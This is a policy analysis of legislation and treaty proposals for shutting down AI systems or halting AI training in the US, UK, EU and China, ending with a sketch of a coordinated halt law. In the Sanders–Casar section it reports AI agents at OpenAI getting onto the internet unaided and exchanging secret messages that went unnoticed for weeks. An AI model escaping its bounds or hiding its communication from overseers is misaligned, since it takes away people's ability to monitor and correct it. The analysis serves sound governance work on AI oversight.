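The sponsors also describe broader powers than their draft grants. Lieu's office said the Secretary could order the shutdown of a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but under the draft the Secretary can give an order only after an incident "has occurred". The draft does tell the Secretary to consider requiring companies to be ready to throttle or suspend a system when there is evidence of a credible risk.

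#### Training runs and international decisions

The Secretary's power to halt training under the act is doubtful. The act lists ways to stop a service that is already running, but the list is not exhaustive, and the Secretary must also consider measures that throttle a system's "compute allocation". After an incident with a released model, the Secretary might therefore order the company to stop training its successor. But a court that applied the major questions doctrine would probably require clearer statutory language, and the company would argue that the incident involved a different system.

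The draft does not refer to any international agreement or body. If twenty governments agreed to halt training because they feared the next generation of models, the Secretary could not issue an order on that ground.

#### Arguments for and against

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said that no law guarantees that developers can shut down their own systems. This is the best argument for the bill, because a company can't obey an order to stop its system if it has no way to do so. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compared such controls to brakes, which let cars go faster. Lieu's office also cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll probably overstates support, because few people have heard arguments against the proposal.

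Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI supported the bill but said that the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI needed more work. His reservation is fair, because a trigger based on an incident works only if people survive the first incident and can still switch the system off. A trigger based on risk would allow earlier action, but it would also make it easier to issue an order like the one in June on disputed evidence.

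The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### The Sanders–Casar ban and pause

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a much stronger proposal on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. It would apply to development itself, whether or not an incident had occurred.

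Sanders and Casar's bill, summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would permanently ban developing or deploying "artificial superintelligence". The term covers a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers a system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the American government.

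Superintelligence generally refers to AI that surpasses human reasoning, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explained, but under its first definition the bill would also ban AI that only equals it. A prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale in 2026 match people across a broad range of tasks. That is a serious weakness in a law with severe criminal penalties, because American courts can strike down a criminal statute that does not clearly state what it forbids.

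The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

The second main part is a pause on advanced AI development, which would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had made its rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans to the department before development and get its approval before releasing a model to the public. The department would monitor the most advanced systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. The sponsors' summary gives no computing threshold for "advanced" development, though Casar said the pause would not cover all AI systems.

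People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution.

#### A pause without a standby power

The law itself would start the pause, without a finding by any official, which would avoid arguments about whether an emergency existed. But the pause would also end through a domestic decision. A President could shorten it by having the department write weak rules quickly, or prolong it by delaying the rules for years. Even a willing government might need a long time to staff the new department and then write rules for a fast-changing technology.

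The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls for the same purpose. The new department would work on this with the State Department. But the pause would apply whether or not other countries joined it, and the summary includes no power for the government to restart the pause to carry out a later international decision.

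Sanders argued that companies should not make their products more advanced while their own leaders admit to losing control of them. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sanders' office, also presents the bill as a way to hold companies to their own promises. Anthropic, for example, said in 2023 that it would pause scaling new models if the technology outpaced its safeguards. The announcement also describes an incident that became known in July, in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found their own way onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. If those agents were running on an unreleased model, the Sanders–Casar bill could have applied to them, but the Kill Switch Act might not have.

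Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. They object that foreign developers would keep training. President Trump took a similar view, telling the UN General Assembly that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and repeating his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He would therefore probably veto the bill if it reached him. Steinhauser, who had endorsed the Kill Switch Act, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for a more measured approach.

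### British proposals to shut down data centres

In Britain, supporters of a shutdown power tried to add it to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill already before Parliament that updates the security rules for essential services and extends them to data centres. Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed "last-resort powers" in an amendment to the bill (UK Parliament, *Alex Sobel's amendment*, 2026). Eleven other MPs signed it, including Conservatives, a member of Plaid Cymru and an independent.

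The Commons debated Sobel's amendment with many others on 16 June, as Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records. MPs passed the bill the same day without the amendment. Lord Clement-Jones and two other peers then proposed a revised version of it, listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

The peers' version would let ministers make regulations allowing the Secretary of State to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system available to an essential service or to many people in Britain. The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise of an important computer network, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. The amendment defines such a risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential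 services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

Operators would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure line to the government, and hold regular emergency exercises. Those who failed to do so could face up to two years in prison. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of an order and try to arrange a debate, but neither House would have to approve the order.

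The amendment has some drafting problems. It would not create the power itself, so a government that opposed the idea could accept the clause and never make the regulations. The offence covers failure to meet the preparatory requirements but does not expressly cover disobeying a shutdown order, although the regulations could add that duty. The peers also inserted a new subsection on penalties without correcting the references that follow it, so the provision on applying to the High Court, which could order compensation, cites the wrong subsection. Even if that were corrected, the right to apply would cover enforcement action against a suspected offence but might not cover the original shutdown order. A company could probably still seek ordinary judicial review.

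#### Whether it would reach training

This proposal could give a government more power over AI training than the Kill Switch Act, because closing a data centre would stop any training inside it. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, said the proposal would be useful if someone were developing superintelligent AI on British soil, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The proposal's text only partly supports him. A minister could act if a model in training had already broken into other systems, but not merely because of what the model might do later.

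Clement-Jones proposed a separate amendment that would let the government's AI Security Institute set standards for the most advanced systems, inspect them, and require a company to suspend one that failed to conform. The institute could act without an incident having occurred, when a system's capabilities posed a material risk to the networks behind essential services. Its power to suspend would cover the "provision or deployment" of a system but would not expressly cover its training.

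#### Why the government refused

On 4 September, UK ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks (Howse, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, 2026). A week later, the Cabinet Office rejected a call for an AI "kill switch", saying that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by*, 2026). A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere (quoted in Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that the switch would do little to protect people from superintelligence built in the United States.

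These objections are persuasive against relying on a British switch alone, but weaker against having one, since it could still stop an attack run from a British data centre. Any country could make the same argument about its own part in a joint halt. Denmark's share of the March oil release was too small to affect the world price by itself, but Denmark still needed a law that let it contribute.

*An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) raised another criticism, that a British shutdown power would not help if another government switched off a model that British services needed. The article reported calls for British firms to rely less on foreign technology. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, had warned of such a foreign shutdown in the June debate, citing the American order on Fable 5.

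#### The government's own clause

On 19 October the government proposed its own clause. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it would help officials find out how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring, and detailed regulations would follow after consultation. Smith (2026) wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests, and impose sanctions on those that refused. A developer could come under the law if an energy company or data centre used its model.

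Smith objected that Parliament would have little time to examine such broad powers, and that Britain depends on quick access to foreign models. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the United States. She blamed regulation, but the British figure cannot reflect a law that Parliament had not yet passed. Companies may have been responding to other rules, such as those on data protection.

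The bill began its committee stage in the Lords on 1 September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). Smith expected the debate on the government's clause to take place on 26 October, during the last stage that allows substantial amendments.

### What the European Commission can order

The EU already has the power to take an AI model off the market. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This is formally a "request", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

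The duties on these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must test these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a danger. Before requesting a measure, the Commission may open a dialogue with the company and make binding any commitments the company offers. The company can challenge a decision in the EU's courts, but the challenge does not automatically suspend the decision.

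The Commission can act before any deaths or loss of control, which makes its power more useful for prevention than the Kill Switch Act. Its power over training is weak, however, because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen before training ends, so the Commission could know about a training run but have no clear power to stop it.

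The EU AI Act arguably gives the Commission some influence over how models are developed. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its use. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice from July 2025 also promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The Commission could use these provisions to press a company that already sells models in Europe, but a company that sells nothing there could ignore the pressure.

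None of these powers depends on an international decision. The Commission might take a global agreement to halt training as evidence that a model was dangerous, but it would still have to justify each measure under the act.

### Suspension powers in China

China's rules for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. Under Article 21, authorities punish violations using existing laws on cybersecurity, data and scientific research. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, authorities can warn the provider and order it to correct the problem. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. If a foreign service breaks the rules, Article 20 lets the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, have other bodies take technical measures, which in practice means blocking the service.

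These rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public there, so the rules give officials no direct power over a training run at a company that has released nothing.

More general laws may fill that gap. The Science and Technology Progress Law forbids research that endangers national security, harms the public interest or violates scientific ethics, and lets authorities order corrections. Ethics rules from 2023 require institutions to review sensitive research, including some work on AI, and allow their ethics committees to suspend or end a project. The government could plausibly use either the law or the rules against a training run it considered dangerous, though neither sets a threshold for AI training or describes a national halt.

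Chinese regulators can restrict an online service within days. On 2 July 2021, two days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York, the Cyberspace Administration announced a security review and stopped Didi from registering new users. On 4 July it ordered app stores to remove the company's main app. The case concerned data, not AI, but it suggests that Beijing would not need a new law to put strong pressure on an AI developer.

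The breadth of these laws makes it easier to order a halt quickly, but also to order one arbitrarily. A company can ask for administrative reconsideration or sue, but a lawsuit does not normally suspend the order, and few companies would expect a Chinese court to overrule a central agency on national security. Other governments might find it hard to tell whether China had carried out a joint halt if officials gave private instructions rather than publishing an order.

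### The measures compared

| Measure | Trigger | Who decides | Reach over training | International link | Review | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | A covered incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | Doubtful; written for systems already on offer | None | Petition to the Secretary; D.C. Circuit | Bill introduced July 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Enactment of the law | Congress, then a new department | Direct | Duty to seek agreements, but none starts or ends the pause | No procedure in the sponsors' summary | Bill unveiled September 2026 |
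| Last-resort powers (UK) | An AI-related compromise that poses a catastrophic risk | Secretary of State, under regulations | Possible through data centres, but only after a compromise | None | High Court for enforcement action; probably judicial review | Government rejected the idea in September 2026 |
| Government clause (UK) | Use of a developer's model in regulated services | Ministers | Inspection and testing; no halt power reported | None reported | Details left to later regulations | Due for debate on 26 October 2026 |
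| AI Act (EU) | Commission considers a measure necessary and appropriate | European Commission | Weak; exempts development before release | None | EU courts | In force; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| 2023 AI rules and general laws (China) | A violation, or a threat to security or the public interest | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | None under the AI rules; plausible under research laws | None | Reconsideration or a lawsuit, with little prospect of success | In force |

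Most of these measures treat a dangerous AI system as a faulty product, which officials can withdraw once it is on sale or has done something wrong. But governments would probably agree to a training halt because they feared an unfinished model. If they agreed to one in December 2026, Chinese officials could probably find a legal basis for stopping their own developers, and the Commission could threaten companies that sell in Europe. The American government would have no clear power to stop a company from training a new model in Texas, even if Congress had passed the Kill Switch Act.

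## What a law for a coordinated AI training halt would have to contain

As of December 2026, no treaty obliges any state to halt AI training. The nearest thing to a commitment is a series of talks between the United States and China. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi opened a dialogue on AI and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In Shenzhen in November, they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026) but did not specify them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi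 agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Trump also repeated his opposition to global AI regulation (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

None of this gives a legislature a halt to implement, and neither do the companies' own promises. Six of them signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow the most advanced development but calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

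### What a draft treaty would require

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to prevent superintelligence until it is safe, published a full draft treaty in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, offer its text as an illustration and call its numbers guesses. Each country would have to:

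- ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and further training of existing models above 10²³;
- report any run above 10²² in advance, and allow it only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site;
- within 120 days, move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities open to inspection;
- restrict research that would make training much more efficient, and pass whatever statutes it needs to punish violations;
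- protect whistleblowers, and admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours.

Under the draft, an international technical body could "issue an order to pause a training run", but the draft does not specify which domestic authority would make the company obey. This gap would matter in a country like Britain, where treaties do not bind companies by themselves.

The law would also need an unusually strong moving reference. The head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately for 30 days if waiting posed a security risk. After that, a council initially made up of only the United States and China would have to approve the change. Those two countries could also amend the treaty for everyone. A British company might therefore have to stop work under a rule on which Britain had no vote, whereas IEA members vote on the decisions they have to carry out.

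Scher and colleagues also sketch earlier stages, in which the two powers would only notify each other of large training runs. A country could carry out that promise with a simple reporting law.

### Which training has to stop

Laws on advanced AI often identify powerful models by the number of operations used to train them. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets the threshold at 10²⁶, and the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵.

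A fixed computing threshold can become badly outdated, as Anthropic's recent disclosures show. The Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (凤凰网, 2026) says that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many used far fewer. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), called this bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. One reply noted that the statement covers only "most" models, so the largest, such as Fable and Mythos, may have used more. Even so, a ban on training runs above 10²⁶ operations would have let Anthropic train several models at or near the frontier.

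Lowering the threshold only postpones the problem. Suppose better methods cut the operations needed to train a model with a given ability by two-thirds every year. A model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years and 3.7 × 10²³ in three, which would put it below the threshold of MIRI's ban. This is why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as training.

Other yardsticks have their own faults:

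- **Cost.** The Kill Switch bill covers systems whose computing power would cost more than $100 million. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at half its rated speed (both assumptions), that buys about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. As computing gets cheaper, the same sum buys more operations, so the threshold rises just when it should fall.
- **Loss.** OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a newly trained model predicts text. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve problems, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out. A company could respect the limit and still make its model much more capable.
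- **Purpose.** Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would limit the computing power a company spends on improving its models' abilities. They would rather cover some harmless work than miss dangerous work. That is sensible for a spending limit but risky in a criminal law, where people need to know in advance what is forbidden.

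The number of computing operations in a training run is still the best basis for an emergency order, because an official can estimate it before the run starts. The law's more important choice is who can change the threshold.

| Who sets the threshold | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | California's 10²⁶ | Clear, and hard to challenge in court | Goes out of date between acts |
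| Regulator | The European Commission can amend the AI Act's 10²⁵ unless the Parliament or Council objects | Can follow the technology | The objection period takes months; companies will lobby |
| International body | MIRI's technical body | The same number everywhere, at once | Foreign officials change what is a crime at home |

A statute could include a clause like this invented one: "No person may carry out a training run above the limit set by the Regulator, which must lie between 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations, counting every stage of training." The legislature would fix the range, and the regulator could adopt a new limit from an international body, if it fell within that range, by publishing a notice. The law should also count runs that a company has split to avoid the limit as a single run.

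The law needs a separate, lower limit on further training of existing models, as in the MIRI draft, because their developers could otherwise keep improving them. Small training runs should stay legal. In June 2026 Anthropic had to train a new filter to fix the reported weakness in Fable 5, and a complete ban on training would have prevented that.

### Starting the halt

Section 251 of EPCA is a good model for the trigger because it requires both an international event and a finding by the President. But the oil treaty's event is a 7 percent shortage, which officials can calculate, whereas governments would halt training because of what an unfinished model might do. The law could instead require that certain states have adopted a joint decision to halt, which anyone can check. The President or minister would then have to find that those states control most of the world's AI computing power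 and have promised to stop at the same hour. Section 254 of EPCA is a small precedent for such reciprocity, because one of its permissions to send data to the IEA lapses if other members withhold theirs.

The orders can also follow section 251, which covers everyone who produces, moves or stores oil. The law should reach the developer, the owner of the data centre and the cloud provider, which may be three different companies. Training is harder to identify than a tank of oil, because a cloud provider may not know what its customer's chips are doing. Scher and colleagues note that, with 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Reinforcement learning blurs this difference, because the model produces huge numbers of answers as it trains. The main duty should therefore fall on the developer, and the cloud provider should be required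 to cut off any customer the regulator names.

Delay would matter more in a training halt than it does with oil. By MIRI's figures, a cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ operations in under three hours and reach 10²⁶ in about 12 days.

Developers would also have to preserve their models and records, so that inspectors could establish what they had trained. The agreement under section 252 makes oil companies keep documents about IEA meetings for five years. A half-trained model needs more protection than meeting records, because it is valuable to thieves and lets its owner resume training quickly if the halt fails. The regulator should therefore be able to require a sealed copy under joint control. European oil law makes certain emergency stocks immune from creditors, and the same protection could stop a bankrupt developer's creditors from selling its model.

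### Inspection and antitrust

Section 254 normally allows the government to send trade secrets to the IEA only after combining companies' figures. Combined figures are enough for estimating oil supplies but not for checking whether a particular company has stopped a training run. The MIRI draft, at the other extreme, would require developers to declare all their code and training data for monitored runs, and would have the technical body pass everything it received to the US and Chinese governments.

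Showing controlled technology to a Chinese inspector can count as an export under American law, which would need an explicit exemption for inspections. The Kill Switch bill, as printed by the US House of Representatives, protects companies' information from public records requests but does not authorise officials to share it with other governments. For a short halt, inspectors could start with power use, chip inventories and records of which jobs ran, and ask for code only if these did not match.

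Companies that want to pause together before any government orders a halt need a different kind of protection, against antitrust liability. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) acknowledges that some useful coordination is "legally challenging, and will require government support". Limits that each company adopts separately, as Pachocki proposed, are legally safer than a joint agreement. But if competitors discuss such limits and then all adopt them, a court might still infer an agreement.

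Section 252, which provides for government-supervised meetings and a defence in antitrust suits, is the obvious model but fits a halt badly. It lets oil companies cooperate to get fuel to customers who lack it, whereas AI companies in a halt would be holding back a product, as cartels do. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion is a good reason to offer only a defence, not immunity, and to exclude agreements on prices, customers or wages. Companies need less protection once a government has ordered the halt, because each is then obeying the law rather than an agreement with competitors. Each country would also have to change its own competition law, since an American defence would not bind European authorities.

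### Compensation, penalties and appeals

A government that takes oil knows roughly what to pay because oil has a market price, but nobody can say what a delayed AI model would have earned. Germany's Energy Security Act provides for compensation, and an AI law could do the same for direct costs such as rent on idle chips. Assuming a developer rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a week's halt would cost about $34 million and a 90-day halt about $430 million. Governments could afford that, but probably not compensation for lost profits. The law should also protect companies from customers who sue because the halt delayed a product, as section 252 does for some oil contracts.

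In the United States, the government's constitutional duty to pay owners depends on what it takes. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that a 32-month freeze on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking of property. In 2015 it held that the government had to pay raisin growers for crops it made them hand over. A temporary order to stop training resembles the freeze, while seizing chips would resemble taking the raisins, so a halt should let owners keep their chips and run existing models on them.

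A halt law would need heavier penalties than those for oil companies, because a developer might expect to gain a decisive lead by disobeying, while an oil company gains only a cargo. The maximum penalty under Britain's general emergency law, three months in prison, would be too weak. The Kill Switch bill's penalty of $20 million a day might also be too weak, and the bill does not penalize minor violations that a company corrects within 30 days. A halt law should let a court forbid the use or sale of any model trained in breach of it, and should make executives personally liable for deliberate violations.

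Companies should be able to appeal quickly while the order stays in force, as under Germany's Energy Security Act. The *Kadi* case shows that they must also see enough of the evidence to respond to it. Customers should have a right to be heard too, a right Legion LegalTech might not have had in June. But the evidence may describe a dangerous capability, so the judge may have to see some of it in private.

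### Ending the halt

A halt could last 90 days at a time, much like an emergency under section 251 or the WHO's temporary recommendations. Each renewal could require a new finding, and the legislature could be required to vote after a year. But the standby authority should be permanent, for the reasons that led Congress to make EPCA's powers permanent in 2005.

There is no visible sign that training has become safe, as there is when supplies return after an oil emergency. A fixed end date could also start a race if every developer resumed at the same time. The law should therefore require two weeks' public notice before training restarts and let the regulator allow smaller runs first. The MIRI treaty would last indefinitely and require 12 months' notice of withdrawal, so a country that implemented it through 90-day orders could break it by failing to renew one.

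### Seven days after a joint decision

Suppose that on a Monday in March 2027 (day 0) the United States, China, Germany, the United Kingdom and others announce a 90-day halt to AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations. The example assumes that all four governments want to comply, that none has passed a new law since December 2026, that Congress has extended the Defense Production Act, and that one developer in each country refuses to stop. The table gives estimates of what would happen under current law.

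| Country | Days 0 and 1 | Days 2 to 4 | Day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | President asks developers to stop; Commerce Department restricts foreign staff and customers | The developer sues, or continues with American staff; Congress considers a bill | Probably no enforceable order unless Congress has acted |
| Germany | Government asks the European Commission to put pressure on companies that sell models in the EU | State authorities consider general police powers, which require a concrete danger; cabinet sends parliament a bill | New act possible; in October 2008 parliament passed a bank rescue within a week |
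| United Kingdom | Ministers consider emergency regulations but may be unable to show that an emergency is about to occur | Parliament could pass an act in a day, as it did for steel | Order in force if Parliament agreed |
| China | Officials instruct developers and cloud providers to stop | Regulators inspect data centres | Training probably stopped, perhaps without a published order |

The country whose companies lead the field would probably be the last to stop. China would then have a good reason to resume, and the halt could collapse even though every government had sincerely agreed to it.

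If all four had the standby law described above, the week could go like this:

1. **Day 0:** The governments publish the decision, including the threshold and a common starting time of noon on day 3, London time.
2. **Day 1:** Each government makes its finding. The President notifies Congress, the German minister signs a regulation, the British minister lays one before Parliament, and China publishes its order. Regulators serve orders on developers and cloud providers.
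3. **Day 2:** Companies save their work. Any company that thinks its run is below the threshold can object, and the regulator answers within 24 hours.
4. **Day 3:** Covered training stops everywhere at noon.
5. **Days 4 to 6:** Inspectors visit the largest data centres, and governments exchange declarations. Companies can ask a court to review their orders.
6. **Day 7:** The governments compare results. Any of them can suspend its own order if another major participant has not stopped.

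This timetable is ambitious, since Germany's oil regulation of March 2026 took eight days to come into force and Austria's took three weeks. Officials could save time by drafting the orders in advance and rehearsing them, as the IEA did with oil sharing. If one country were still likely to need eight days, the common start date would have to move to the second week.

### The case against enacting the power in advance

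Critics can argue that a government would abuse a power to stop research on the basis of a prediction. The June order supports their argument, since officials gave little public evidence for it and set no conditions for lifting it. A joint trigger offers some protection, because a President who wanted to punish one company would first have to persuade China and the other participants to halt their own developers. It protects less well against an abuse that suits all the participating governments. A halt also helps whichever company is ahead when it starts. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar point about Amodei's call for slower development, noting that Anthropic was winning the race. Short orders limit this advantage but cannot remove it.

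Free speech claims would be serious in the United States, where a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A limit on how much computing a company may do is easier to defend, because it applies regardless of what the model outputs and leaves people free to publish and discuss ideas. The research restrictions in the MIRI draft would be much harder to defend, since they extend to teaching and publishing. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. An emergency law would be safer from legal challenge without the research restrictions, although better training methods would then gradually make its computing limit less effective.

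Owners would also object that a halt destroys the value of what they have built. Paying their direct costs would address part of this objection, and a short halt would let them keep their chips, staff and models. Investors would still lose money if the government kept renewing the order, so compensation should rise with each renewal.

Rivals might also fail to comply. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The reciprocity finding deals with open refusal, because no order would take effect until the other main powers had promised to stop. Secret training is harder to deal with. MIRI's researchers think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure about those with 1,000. On their assumptions about speed, a cluster of 1,000 could complete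 a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about four months. A hidden site could therefore do little during a 90-day halt but a good deal during a halt of several years, and it could do more as training methods improved. This is a strong argument against relying on a long halt without much better inspection, but a weaker argument against having the legal power to order a short halt.
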